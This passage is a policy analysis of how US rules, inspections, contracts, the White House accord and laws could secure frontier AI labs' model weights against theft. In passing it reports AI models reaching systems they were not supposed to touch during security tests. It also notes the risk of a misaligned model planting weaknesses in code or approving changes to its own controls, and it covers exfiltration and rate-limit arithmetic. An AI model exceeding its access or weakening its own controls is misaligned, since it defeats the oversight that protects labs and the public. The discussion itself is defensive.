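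A test attack that fails is weaker evidence than one that succeeds. Suppose an AI model has a 1 percent chance of breaking into a lab on each attempt. If testers made 12 attempts, as AISI did with GPT-6.2 Astra, there would be about an 89 percent chance that all of them would fail and the lab would appear secure. An attacker who could make 100 attempts would have about a 63 percent chance of getting in, at a cost of about $16,800 if each attempt cost $168.

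This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that nobody at the lab reacts. If staff noticed the early failures and responded, the attacker might never get close to 100 attempts. Testers should therefore record how quickly the lab detected them as well as whether they got in. A lab that lets testers into a minor system but removes them within ten minutes may be safer than one that keeps them out for a week without noticing their attempts.

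An attack test also covers only the routes the testers try. A two-week test is unlikely to include recruiting an employee over several years or tampering with hardware at the factory. The testers might break in through an office laptop and never check whether former employees still have access to an old backup of the weights. An inspector working through a checklist would be more likely to find that backup.

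The result of a test also depends on where the testers start. AISI plans to test the next version of its network from outside and from a foothold inside, to learn how hard it is to get in and how hard it is to move around afterwards. At an AI lab, testers could also start from an ordinary researcher's account, to imitate a disloyal employee, and from the environment where the lab runs a new model, to imitate the model itself. In AISI's test, the models had to gain control but did not have to carry away terabytes of data unnoticed, so testers could try to move a harmless file the size of the weights out of the lab's network.

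AI is making these tests cheaper. Twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost would total about $2,000, a small fraction of a C3PAO's fee for one assessment. Setting up the test and fixing the flaws found would cost more, but a lab could afford to attack its own systems after every major change instead of once a year.

However, the AI attacker could become a security risk. The summer's incidents happened during security tests, when models reached systems they were not supposed to touch. An inspector who ran a powerful model against a lab's real network might give it a route to the weights. Inspectors could run AI attacks on an isolated copy of the network with dummy weights, and leave the live systems to human testers working under agreed limits. They would have to check that the copy matched the real network, because an attacker could exploit any difference the test missed.

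## Whether rules on ownership, staff and system boundaries would fit an AI company

The defense programs work most smoothly for a company that has no foreign investors, employs American citizens on its sensitive work and can separate that work from the rest of its business. Several leading AI labs have sold minority stakes to foreign state funds. Labs also recruit researchers from abroad, use their model weights daily both to do research and to serve customers, and rebuild their systems much more often than most defense contractors.

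To see how much this matters, consider a hypothetical lab with these invented features:

- It has 4,000 employees, of whom 1,400 are foreign nationals. About 1,000 employees work directly with the model weights, and 400 of those are foreign nationals.
- A Gulf state's investment fund owns 4 percent of the lab in non-voting shares. A second foreign fund owns 6 percent and has the right to a board seat.
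- It rents all its data centers, including one from a company with foreign owners.
- Its chatbot has 300 million users a day.
- It releases a major model every four months.

Suppose the government applied the rules for facility clearances to this lab and treated its weights as if they were classified.

### Foreign investors

The Gulf fund can't elect a director, so a board resolution denying it access to the weights would probably be enough. The second fund has a right to a board seat, so the lab would need a security control agreement, which would require at least one cleared outside director. Neither fund controls the lab, so the lab could avoid the harsher remedies that take away an owner's votes.

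Most of the known Gulf investments in real labs look more like the first fund's. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) lists several, and Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* also names Singapore's GIC as an investor.

| Investor | Country | AI developers it has invested in |
|---|---|---|
| MGX | United Arab Emirates | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI |
| QIA | Qatar | Anthropic, xAI |
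| HUMAIN | Saudi Arabia | xAI |
| GIC | Singapore | Anthropic |

MGX, QIA and GIC were among the many investors in Anthropic's $65 billion funding round in May 2026. The company was valued at $965 billion afterwards, so the round's investors together bought less than 7 percent of it. MGX and QIA had also invested in earlier rounds, when shares were cheaper, so their total stakes may be larger than this round suggests.

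Foreign shareholders are unlikely to have much voting power. Under the arrangements in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its planned stock market listing, a company organized by the founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. A separate trust elects most of the board, and the company's strategic business partners hold mainly non-voting shares. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, where Elon Musk controls matters that need shareholders' approval, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*. A board resolution would therefore probably be enough to address foreign shareholdings in either company, unless a private agreement gives a foreign shareholder more power.

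However, investors can have influence without votes. HUMAIN put $3 billion into xAI and plans to develop a 500-megawatt data center with it in Saudi Arabia, according to Semafor's *Saudi’s HUMAIN invests $3B in Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). A lab might find it hard to refuse an investor's requests if it relied on such a site or expected to need the investor's money again next year. Some of these investors are also close to foreign governments. MGX's chairman, for example, is the UAE's national security adviser. Anthropic refused Gulf money on national security and moral grounds before changing its mind.

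A company may not know who its investors are. In February 2026, Senators Warren and Kim cited reports, based on court records, that middlemen had been selling SpaceX shares to Chinese investors (*Letter to the Department of Defense on Chinese Investment in SpaceX*). The senators worried that such investors could gain access to private information about the company's contracts and suppliers.

The defense rules on ownership would probably need the least change. A lab's board resolution would cover model weights, training methods and security plans instead of classified information. The lab could also withhold technical information from all shareholders, so a hidden investor would learn no more than a known one. Inspectors would still need to review the lab's loans, leases and largest customers to judge whether a foreign partner had gained influence in some other way.

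### Ownership reviews for unclassified contracts

A lab can sell the Defense Department an ordinary subscription without a facility clearance, and the clearance rules then don't require anyone to review its investors. Congress tried to close this gap for defense contractors in general with section 847 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2020. The section directed the department to make companies with contracts worth more than $5 million disclose their main owners and any foreign control or influence, even if their work is unclassified.

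The department took more than six years to propose a contracting rule. The proposal, published in the Federal Register (2026) on May 7, would require companies to file the same foreign-interests questionnaire as applicants for facility clearances, and DCSA would review it. If the government found a risk that the company could reduce, the company would have to agree to do so within 90 days of winning the contract.

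The department estimates that the rule would affect 37,740 companies. The law firm Pillsbury calls this a nearly 20-fold expansion. The department reached its rough estimate by multiplying the 3,774 companies that win such contracts in an average year by two bidders per award and five subcontractors per company. The rule would add a great deal of work for DCSA, which is already far behind its own schedule for security reviews.

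Commercial products and services would be exempt, which could include a lab's standard AI model. But a senior official could remove the exemption if a contract posed a potential risk to national security because of "sensitive data, systems, or processes." The department has not named the official. Covington's *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't define the sensitive data or systems either. Contractors' lawyers and trade groups have complained that the exemption is unclear, according to Law360's *DOD Urged To Clarify Foreign Owner Rule For Contract Bidders*.

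This vagueness could bring AI labs within the rule. A lab's commercial weights are not CUI, but an official could reasonably call them sensitive data. The department's argument that the risk relates to "the ownership of the company and not necessarily what is being procured" supports a broad reading. Section 847 might then become the first defense rule under which officials examine a lab's investors because of its commercial models. The rule would still apply only if the lab had a defense contract, and it would not require officials to check how well the lab protected its networks.

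The comment period ended on July 6, and the department does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026. A Senate defense bill would lower the threshold to $500,000, according to Covington's *Congress Considers Further FOCI Reforms as DoW Moves to Expand Disclosure Requirements* (2026).

### Staff who are not citizens

Normally, only US citizens can get a security clearance. The NISPOM makes a narrow exception for a foreign national with unusual skills urgently needed for a particular contract, but only for access up to the Secret level. A company can't staff a whole research department this way. If the hypothetical lab had to follow the rule, 400 of the 1,000 people who work with its weights would have to stop working with them.

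The other 600 would have to wait. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reported the average times for defense industry employees in the third quarter of fiscal year 2026.

| Clearance | Starting the case | Investigation | Decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 21 days | 59 days | 117 days | 197 days |
| Top Secret | 20 days | 97 days | 126 days | 243 days |

Earlier figures were lower, at 156 and 227 days, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). But DCSA used to leave out the slowest tenth of cases and now counts every case, so the increase may not be real. Faster investigations alone would not solve the problem, because officials now spend longer deciding on a case than investigating it. At the hypothetical lab, a new researcher who needed a Top Secret clearance could miss two model releases while waiting.

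The leading labs don't appear to publish how many of their staff are foreign nationals. The best-known data on AI researchers come from the think tank MacroPolo, which studied researchers who published at a major AI conference in 2022. Of those in the top fifth who worked at American institutions, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. The share of foreign nationals at a lab could be quite different, because these figures include people at universities and some of those educated abroad have since become US citizens. But the figures suggest that a citizens-only rule would exclude many of the best researchers.

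Anthropic has told investors that immigration restrictions could hurt its ability to hire and keep staff, and in 2023 it told the government that it had filled some positions through the H-1B visa program for skilled workers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*). Excluding these workers could also make a lab less secure if some of them are the engineers who know its systems best.

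In June 2026, the US government briefly imposed a nationality rule on Anthropic. It ordered the company to deny all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because it was concerned that users could get around their safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to switch both models off for all customers to be sure of complying. Two weeks later, the Commerce Department let it restore Mythos 5 to a small group of approved partners (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026).

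That order covered anyone who used the models, and Anthropic received it on the day it had to comply. A lab could restrict access to its weights by nationality much more easily, since it knows who its employees are. But the episode shows how disruptive a nationality rule can be when a company has not designed its systems for one.

Separating vetting from citizenship would work better. A clearance gives someone access to the government's secrets, which most AI researchers don't need. The government already investigates CMMC assessors without giving them clearances, and it could do the same for lab employees of any nationality. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving AI developers more access to government vetting programs. The added workload would be manageable, since DCSA continuously checks the records of about 984,000 people in industry for signs of trouble, and five labs with 4,000 employees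 each would add only about 2 percent.

American investigators may be unable to check what a foreign researcher did during ten years in China, or whether the Chinese government could put pressure on relatives there. Vetting can fail for citizens too, as the cases of Edward Snowden and Harold Martin show, so the lab should also limit what any one person can do. If only 30 administrators could handle complete copies of the weights, and each needed a colleague's approval to export one, the government could vet those 30 first and most thoroughly.

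A few people would still need full clearances so that the government could share classified intelligence with them. The lab could probably find enough citizens, but it might have to change who holds certain jobs. A defense contractor's board can exclude a foreign executive from classified work, but the hypothetical lab couldn't sensibly exclude a foreign head of research from its research. It might instead need a cleared deputy who could receive warnings about spies and act on them.

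### Weights in a small enclave

Contractors often reduce the cost of CMMC by keeping CUI in an enclave, a small part of the network with its own defenses. An AI lab has much more trouble keeping its model weights in an enclave because it uses them constantly.

Suppose the hypothetical lab's best model takes up one terabyte and runs on 100,000 chips, in groups of 16. If each group held a complete copy, there would be 6,250 copies in use, not counting backups, unfinished versions and researchers' experiments. Because a thief would need only one, the lab would have to protect every copy.

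The people who use a model usually don't need its files. Customers send requests to the model and receive answers, and many researchers could work the same way. The lab could therefore put the machines that hold the weights in an enclave and let only requests and answers cross its boundary. The enclave would contain many machines, but few people could enter it.

The lab could then limit how much data leaves the enclave, but the limit would have to allow for the chatbot's ordinary answers, and a thief could hide a copy of the weights among them. If each of the chatbot's 300 million users received ten answers a day, at two kilobytes each, six terabytes would leave every day, which is six times the size of the weights.

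Limits on each group of chips would work better. Each group would send out only about one gigabyte of answers a day. If the lab capped each group's output at twice that, a thief who controlled one group would have about a gigabyte a day to spare and would need nearly three years to remove the weights. But a thief who controlled 1,000 groups could do it in about a day, so the lab would also have to make sure no single account could control many groups, and investigate if many groups came close to their caps at once.

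Researchers are harder to keep outside the enclave than customers, because some train the model further, change how it runs or study the numbers inside it. They could send their code in and receive only the results, but this would slow them down whenever an experiment failed for an unexpected reason. Someone would also have to check that the code didn't copy the weights into its results.

A lab could accept some of that delay for its best model and allow freer access to smaller or older ones. An inspector might have to examine systems used by 1,000 of the hypothetical lab's employees, but could probably leave out the payroll and sales departments. An inspection of that size would be expensive for a machine shop, but a frontier lab could afford it.

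Limits on how much data can leave a lab's systems would protect training methods poorly, because a valuable idea can fit in a message too short to trigger them. The lab would have to rely more on vetting its staff and restricting each project's documents to the people working on it.

### What data center owners would have to prove

The hypothetical lab doesn't own the buildings where its weights are, so an inspector would also have to examine the companies that do. A cloud provider's staff maintain the machines and run some of the software beneath the lab's own. The provider would have to show that:

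- its administrators can't read the weights, in storage or in use, without the lab's approval
- the lab controls the encryption keys
- it vets the people who can touch the machines and records what they do
- it destroys failed drives before they leave the building
- other customers on the same site can't reach the lab's systems

Some newer chips can help with the first of these by keeping data encrypted in memory and producing a signed report of what software is running. The lab can check this report before it sends its weights to a machine. Researchers have defeated some of these protections by tampering with the hardware, so the provider would still need guards, cameras and locked cages.

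The building may have a different owner than the machines inside it. In August 2026, the Australian investment firm Macquarie (2026) announced a new business to develop data centers and lease them to Anthropic. Funds managed by Macquarie and Singapore's GIC will own the business, and they plan to build mainly in the United States at first. A foreign landlord doesn't necessarily have access to a tenant's computers, but an inspector should confirm that the landlord's maintenance staff can't enter the computer rooms.

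Sites abroad are more difficult because American inspectors would need the host country's permission to visit, and that country's government could enter the building by force or under its own laws. A lab could keep the weights of its best models in the United States and run only older models at such sites, though customers there would get a worse product.

The number of inspections may be less of a problem than it seems, because labs rent computing from many of the same providers. Inspectors could assess a provider's general security once and use the result for every lab that rents from it, much as CMMC relies on FedRAMP for cloud services. They would then check only what differs about each lab's machines. Labs should also write inspectors' right of entry into their leases before signing. This is urgent because of the scale of the leases being agreed. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*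 (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to $417 billion of future computing and infrastructure leases.

### The classified work labs already do

Some AI models already run in enclaves. In 2024, Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 on a cloud with no connection to the public internet for US intelligence agencies to use. That year, Anthropic began offering its Claude models through the defense software company Palantir, on Amazon's servers, for work up to the Secret level.

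In 2025, OpenAI also put one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. In February 2026, it announced an agreement to supply models for the Defense Department's classified networks, with security-cleared OpenAI engineers helping to run the models.

The department's use of AI can be extensive. In June 2026, during its dispute with Anthropic, it said that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off the company's models, according to Fortune (2026). It didn't say how many of those workflows involved classified information.

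These arrangements reveal little about security in the rest of a lab. When a model runs on a cleared partner's system, the government approves the partner's buildings, staff and computers. Even if the lab has its own clearance, the government authorizes only the systems that hold classified information. Those checks don't cover the lab's commercial copies of the model, which may be almost identical.

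Tampering is an even bigger concern for the government, because the lab trains the model before it reaches the classified network. If an intruder altered the model during training, the government could itself bring the altered version past the network's defenses. It therefore has good reason to ask how the lab protected the model from the start of training, as well as how the customer will protect it afterwards.

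The classified projects show that a model can work without an internet connection. They also give some labs cleared engineers who know what government inspectors expect and could help set up the first inspections of the commercial clusters.

### New models and new clusters

The hypothetical lab would release nine major models in the three years that a CMMC certificate lasts. If it also opened two data centers a year, by the end it would be using six sites that didn't exist when the assessor visited. Real labs can move faster. Anthropic first shared a Mythos model with selected organizations in April 2026 and released Fable 5, a public model of the same class, in June.

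A new model doesn't by itself make a lab's certificate out of date. If the lab puts the new weights on the same machines, with the same controls, an inspector has little to reassess. The certificate risks going out of date when the lab stores weights in new places, adds ways to reach them or changes the controls. A lab and its inspectors could agree in advance how to handle each kind of change.

| Change at the hypothetical lab | What the inspectors could require |
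|---|---|
| New weights on an approved cluster | Ordinary monitoring |
| New data center or cloud provider | An inspection before a complete copy of the weights arrives |
| New research tool that can read the weights | A second person's approval, with inspectors checking a sample |
| New code for the access controls | Automatic tests before the code goes into use, with inspectors checking the tests |

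The last of these changes may happen many times a day, and AI increasingly writes the code. Anthropic has told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and that a misaligned model could introduce weaknesses into its systems, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). An inspector couldn't read all that code, but could try to get a harmful change past the tests and check that no model can approve changes to the controls that restrain it.

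Inspectors would still need to reexamine the whole system regularly, perhaps once a year, because twenty research tools that are each safe enough to approve might together give one employee a way to export the weights.

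## What legal power could bind an AI company to such checks

An AI lab can turn inspectors away unless it has agreed to let them in or a law gives them the right to enter. Defense contractors agree to inspections in exchange for government work, and labs could do the same. Labs could also promise the White House or the public that they will accept outside checks. Congress could require checks at every frontier developer, including any that sell nothing to the government.

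### A contract rule for AI systems

The closest thing to a CMMC for AI is section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual defense policy law that Congress passed in December 2025. It directs the Defense Department to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI systems it acquires, and to require contractors to follow it. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025).

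Section 1513 covers AI systems that the department acquires, whereas CMMC covers the government's information. The section extends to "all associated components" involved in developing and running a system. These include most of what a thief would want from a lab: the source code, the model weights, the training data and the details of the training methods.

The section applies to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such a system under an agreement with the department. Both the lab that trained a model and a cloud company that hosts it for the military would have to follow the framework. It is less clear whether the section covers a data center owner that deals only with the lab.

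The framework must address:

- counterfeit parts and "poisoned" training data, which an attacker has altered to change how a model behaves
- tampering with AI systems
- theft or accidental exposure of systems or data
- continuous monitoring and incident reporting
- security training and insider threats in the department's own workforce

The last item leaves out the lab's employees, who are better placed to steal the weights than most soldiers or officials. The department could still cover employees under theft, because the list isn't exhaustive.

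Congress also set a much higher target than CMMC Level 2. The framework must give priority to the most capable AI systems, and its strictest requirements must provide protection similar to what national security systems receive. Those systems include the military's classified networks.

The section's reach depends on what it means to "acquire" an AI system. If the department buys ordinary subscriptions to a lab's chatbot, then on a broad reading it has acquired the system, and the lab has to protect every copy of the weights behind it. On a narrow reading, the department has bought only a service, and the framework would apply instead to models that a lab adapts or installs for the military. A lab's lawyers could support the narrow reading by citing the section's statement that requirements should be "narrowly tailored" to what each company does.

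### Waiting for the framework

Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework, only for an update to Congress, which was due by June 16, 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *CMMC for AI?*, 2026). After that date, *Binders won't stop bullets*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argued that the content of the framework mattered more than the report to Congress. The department does not appear to have published the framework by early December 2026.

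Crowell & Moring note that CMMC also began with a provision in a defense policy law and took years to finalize. That law passed at the end of 2019, and Phase 1 began almost six years later. At the same pace, security requirements for AI would reach contracts in late 2031.

Congress told the department to build the AI framework, as far as feasible, as an extension of existing ones, and it named CMMC as one of them. CMMC certification was suspended in July, but the department can still build on CMMC's security requirements, which remain in force. However, section 1513 doesn't specify who should check whether a company complies. If the department copied its current practice for CUI, AI labs would assess themselves.

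The department's priorities may also delay or weaken the framework. Section 1513 requires the secretary of defense to weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, contrast this with a January 2026 strategy memo in which Secretary Pete Hegseth declared that "speed wins." They think Congress may have to press the department to take the security benefits seriously.

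Another provision of the same law directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by foreign states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). That guidance could help every lab, including those without defense contracts, but guidance alone isn't binding.

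### What a contract can't reach

Section 1513 does not bind a lab that sells nothing to the Defense Department. Even a lab with defense contracts may have a newer research model that it hasn't sold to anyone. That model could be the most valuable thing the lab owns, and the framework would probably not cover it until the department acquired it.

Contracts also give the department less leverage over AI labs than over traditional defense suppliers. In 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Anthropic raised more than 300 times the maximum value of one such contract in its May 2026 funding round. A machine shop that depends on the Pentagon has little choice about inspections, but a lab that found inspections too intrusive could give up a contract of that size. It might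 still accept them to protect its reputation, keep its other government customers or get secret intelligence about who is trying to steal from it.

The bill in Vincent's article would use the same kind of leverage to get more information out of labs. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed it in the fall of 2026. It would apply to companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million with the department, subject to some other conditions. They would have to tell the department:

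- what security measures they use and who has access to their model weights
- about any unauthorized access, theft or sabotage, and suspected incidents that could seriously affect security
- about past cases in which models evaded safeguards or took worrying actions without being asked

A company would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability. It would also have to certify at least every 90 days that its information was still accurate, whereas CMMC requires an affirmation only once a year.

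This would give the government much better information about the labs than it has now. A false certification might also expose a company to liability under the False Claims Act, because it would be tied to a defense contract. But the security guidance in the bill would be voluntary, and the reports would come from the companies, so a theft that a lab hadn't noticed would go unreported.

Procurement rules can also tie security to unrelated demands. BDO's *Proposed GSAR 552.239-7001* summarizes a contract clause proposed for the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for civilian agencies. The clause would require AI contractors to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours. It would also give the government the right to use their systems for any lawful purpose and let GSA test models for "ideological neutrality." If a lab gave up the contract because it rejected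 the usage rights or neutrality testing, the government would not get its incident reports.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

A conflict over such terms can lead the Defense Department to designate a company a supply-chain risk, as it did with Anthropic. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept restrictions. Such designations are meant to protect the military from products that could expose it to sabotage or spying.

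The government argues that Anthropic's continuing influence over its models is a security risk. A commander who relies on a model during an operation does need to know that the supplier won't alter or restrict it. Anthropic argues in the case that the government punished it for its views on how the military should use AI.

Courts have accepted both arguments, in cases under different laws. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation 2–1, with the majority accepting the government's argument about Anthropic's influence. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according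 to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

The disagreement was mainly about how the military could use Claude, not how well Anthropic protected its weights. A lab that has watched this dispute may worry that the department would use an inspector's findings against it in a later argument over price or policy. That worry would give the lab a reason to show inspectors as little as possible.

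The majority's reasoning could also conflict with good security. A developer that can update a model, restrict it or shut it down has the kind of influence the government objected to. But an inspector worried about a misbehaving model would want the lab to be able to stop it quickly.

Excluding a company from defense contracts also frees it from the rules those contracts impose. In May 2026, the department announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks, and Anthropic was not among them. If the section 1513 framework appeared while Anthropic had no defense contracts, it would not apply to one of the world's leading AI developers, even though foreign intelligence services would want Anthropic's weights just as much as before.

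### The White House accord

An agreement can cover companies that have no government contracts. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new term for AI). Under the accord, each company should have four layers of checks: internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee all of them (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

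*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates for these steps that the companies agreed to in early December. By December 31, each company is supposed to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a board committee meeting.

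The accord hardly covers the security of model weights. Its text, quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, calls for companies to monitor what their models can do in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. They must also ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways." The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) describes the controls as a way to thwart hacking attempts, but the accord's text refers to hacking by the companies' own models.

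Measures that keep a model inside a test environment may also make it harder for a person to break in. But an auditor could confirm that every control in the accord was working without checking whether a single employee could copy the weights. The companies could close this gap themselves by adding protection against theft to the minimum standards due in January.

The accord also does little to ensure that the audits are thorough. Each company hires its own auditor, and the accord sets no date for the auditor to finish, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for work that starts much later. There is no stated penalty for a company that ignores the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

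An AI company that breaks its promises about security can face action by the Federal Trade Commission for deceiving consumers, and lawsuits from shareholders over misleading statements. Such cases depend on showing that a specific statement was false, which is harder when the promise is as vague as "robust internal controls."

The accord also lacks Microsoft and Amazon, which attended the White House event but didn't sign (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Their absence matters because both run data centers that other companies use for AI, so an inspection of a lab's weights might well extend to those data centers.

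According to Newsday, an executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 lets the government examine the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged him to publish the framework for these reviews. It is sensible to keep a particular lab's defenses secret, but if the framework is secret too, outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers look at security at all.

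The advantage of an agreement is speed. The accord's first deadlines came about three months after the signing, whereas section 1513 had not produced a public framework after almost a year. The accord also says it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time." If the companies carry out those steps, Congress can see what outside auditors can do at a lab before deciding what to require.

### What a law could add

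Mitch and colleagues at RAND compared a law with the alternatives. They used seven case studies from industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They also interviewed experts from government, AI companies and cybersecurity, and reviewed published research.

They concluded that a successful program needs an organization with enough authority and expertise, clear security requirements, a way to check compliance, and penalties or rewards that make companies comply. Programs weak in one of these had more frequent security gaps. No requirements have been published under Section 1513, although it has authority behind it, and the accord has auditors but no penalties.

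The researchers then designed three possible programs for AI developers and compared them with a fourth option, voluntary cooperation.

| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | High |
| Authorization to sell AI to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
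| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

Government-enforced standards would need a new law from Congress. A new institute in the Commerce Department would sort developers by risk, approve their security plans and inspect them in person. Developers would also have to report incidents and submit quarterly risk reports. If a lab didn't comply, the institute could order it to correct the problem, fine it, publicize the failure or suspend its operations. DCSA has a similar power to suspend classified work, but it has no such power over a lab's commercial models.

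The authorization program would extend FedRAMP from cloud services to AI developers. Private assessors would do the audits. Like section 1513, the program would cover only companies that want government business. The researchers expect this to limit how strict it could be, because demanding rules might drive developers away.

Under industry-led certification, a consortium of companies would write the standards and keep a public list of the companies that passed. The consortium could remove a company from the list but couldn't stop it from training models. Under the fourth option, the government would share intelligence and offer services such as attack tests to companies that wanted them, but there would be no common standards to enforce.

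For protection against theft, the accord is closest to self-regulation, though it doesn't fit any of these categories exactly. It has outside auditors, as an industry certificate would, but no shared security standard yet and no public list that a company could be removed from.

The ratings describe programs that work as designed, but defense programs often haven't. DCSA has strong powers over cleared companies but reviews only about a third of the facilities it oversees in a year, so a law that gave an institute the same powers and too few inspectors might not deserve a "high" for security. The ratings also don't identify one best option. The researchers say the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous AI is likely to be, and that strict government standards make more sense if it could cause a catastrophe.

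A law would also have to deal with labs that refuse entry, since a lab bound only by a law would not have consented to inspections in a contract. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if a business won't let them in. They can get one by showing that they chose the business under a neutral inspection plan, even without evidence that it has broken a rule. The court has allowed inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries, such as mining. A law for AI labs could provide for quick warrants rather than rely on courts to add frontier AI to that group.

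### Proposals for a federal law

Several proposals would bind AI companies without relying on defense contracts. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a law for frontier labs in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. A lab would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

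Amodei is mainly concerned that AI may advance faster than people can control it, which is a different problem from theft. But evaluators who already work inside a lab could learn its systems well enough to check its security too, if the law gave them that task. The power to block training could also keep a lab from creating valuable weights on an insecure cluster.

*The Great American AI Act*, a House discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office, has definitions that refer to a model's catastrophic risks and its anticipated benefits. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework includes third-party audits and conditions on government purchases. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that, although the blueprint reads like a list of duties, its most important requirements depend on earlier steps that it doesn't state.

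The same objection would apply to a law on the security of model weights. If Congress required annual inspections from the day the law took effect, the first inspectors would probably have to use each lab's own description of its security.

The current administration may not want such a law. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

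### What California already requires

States can act without waiting for Congress. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that describes how they protect unreleased model weights from theft and tampering.

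This includes the newest research models, which section 1513 might not cover. SB 53 also bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their own frameworks, protects certain employees who report dangers, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. A lab can therefore be fined for making false statements about its security even if it has no government contracts.

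But SB 53 doesn't set a minimum level of security or require an outside audit. A lab could comply by publishing a modest plan and following it. One part of the law's definition of a "critical safety incident" covers unauthorized access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, so a lab wouldn't have to report under that part if a spy copied the weights and nobody was hurt. The Banks-Gillibrand bill would require a report within 72 hours even if nobody was hurt.

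New York has also enacted reporting requirements for frontier developers. Basumallik and colleagues compare both states' approach with recent federal provisions, which leave many details open. A state law could authorize state inspectors to visit labs, but they would have less access than federal officials to intelligence about foreign spies.

### Cost and competition

Government-enforced standards would cost companies more than RAND's other options. Labs could easily afford the inspections, but slowing down researchers and rebuilding systems to meet the standard would cost more.

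One advantage of a law over a contract or a promise is that it can hold every frontier developer to the same rule, so none loses ground to the others by complying. A lab that restricts access to its weights voluntarily may fall behind a rival that doesn't. Congress could exempt smaller companies with a threshold like SB 53's, although a company just below it might still have a model worth stealing.

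Foreign developers would not have to follow the rule, so it could still reduce American labs' lead. Whether this is a good reason to reject the rule depends on how much it reduces the risk of theft. Suppose a lab is 26 weeks ahead of its closest foreign rival, and the checks delay it by two weeks. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead, the checks are worth the delay as long as they reduce the chance of theft by more than about 8 percentage points.

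The required reduction would be larger if every new model brought another delay, or if the thief lacked the chips to make full use of the weights. It would be smaller if the theft also gave dangerous abilities to criminals or terrorists. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers, but the example shows why the usual argument about regulation and competition is weaker for a security rule, which, unlike most rules, would also protect the lead that its critics are worried about.

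### Who would control the inspectors

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture," according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to control. Large labs could favor security rules they already meet but newer competitors would struggle to afford. They might also persuade the government to adopt a standard that does not cover their weaknesses.

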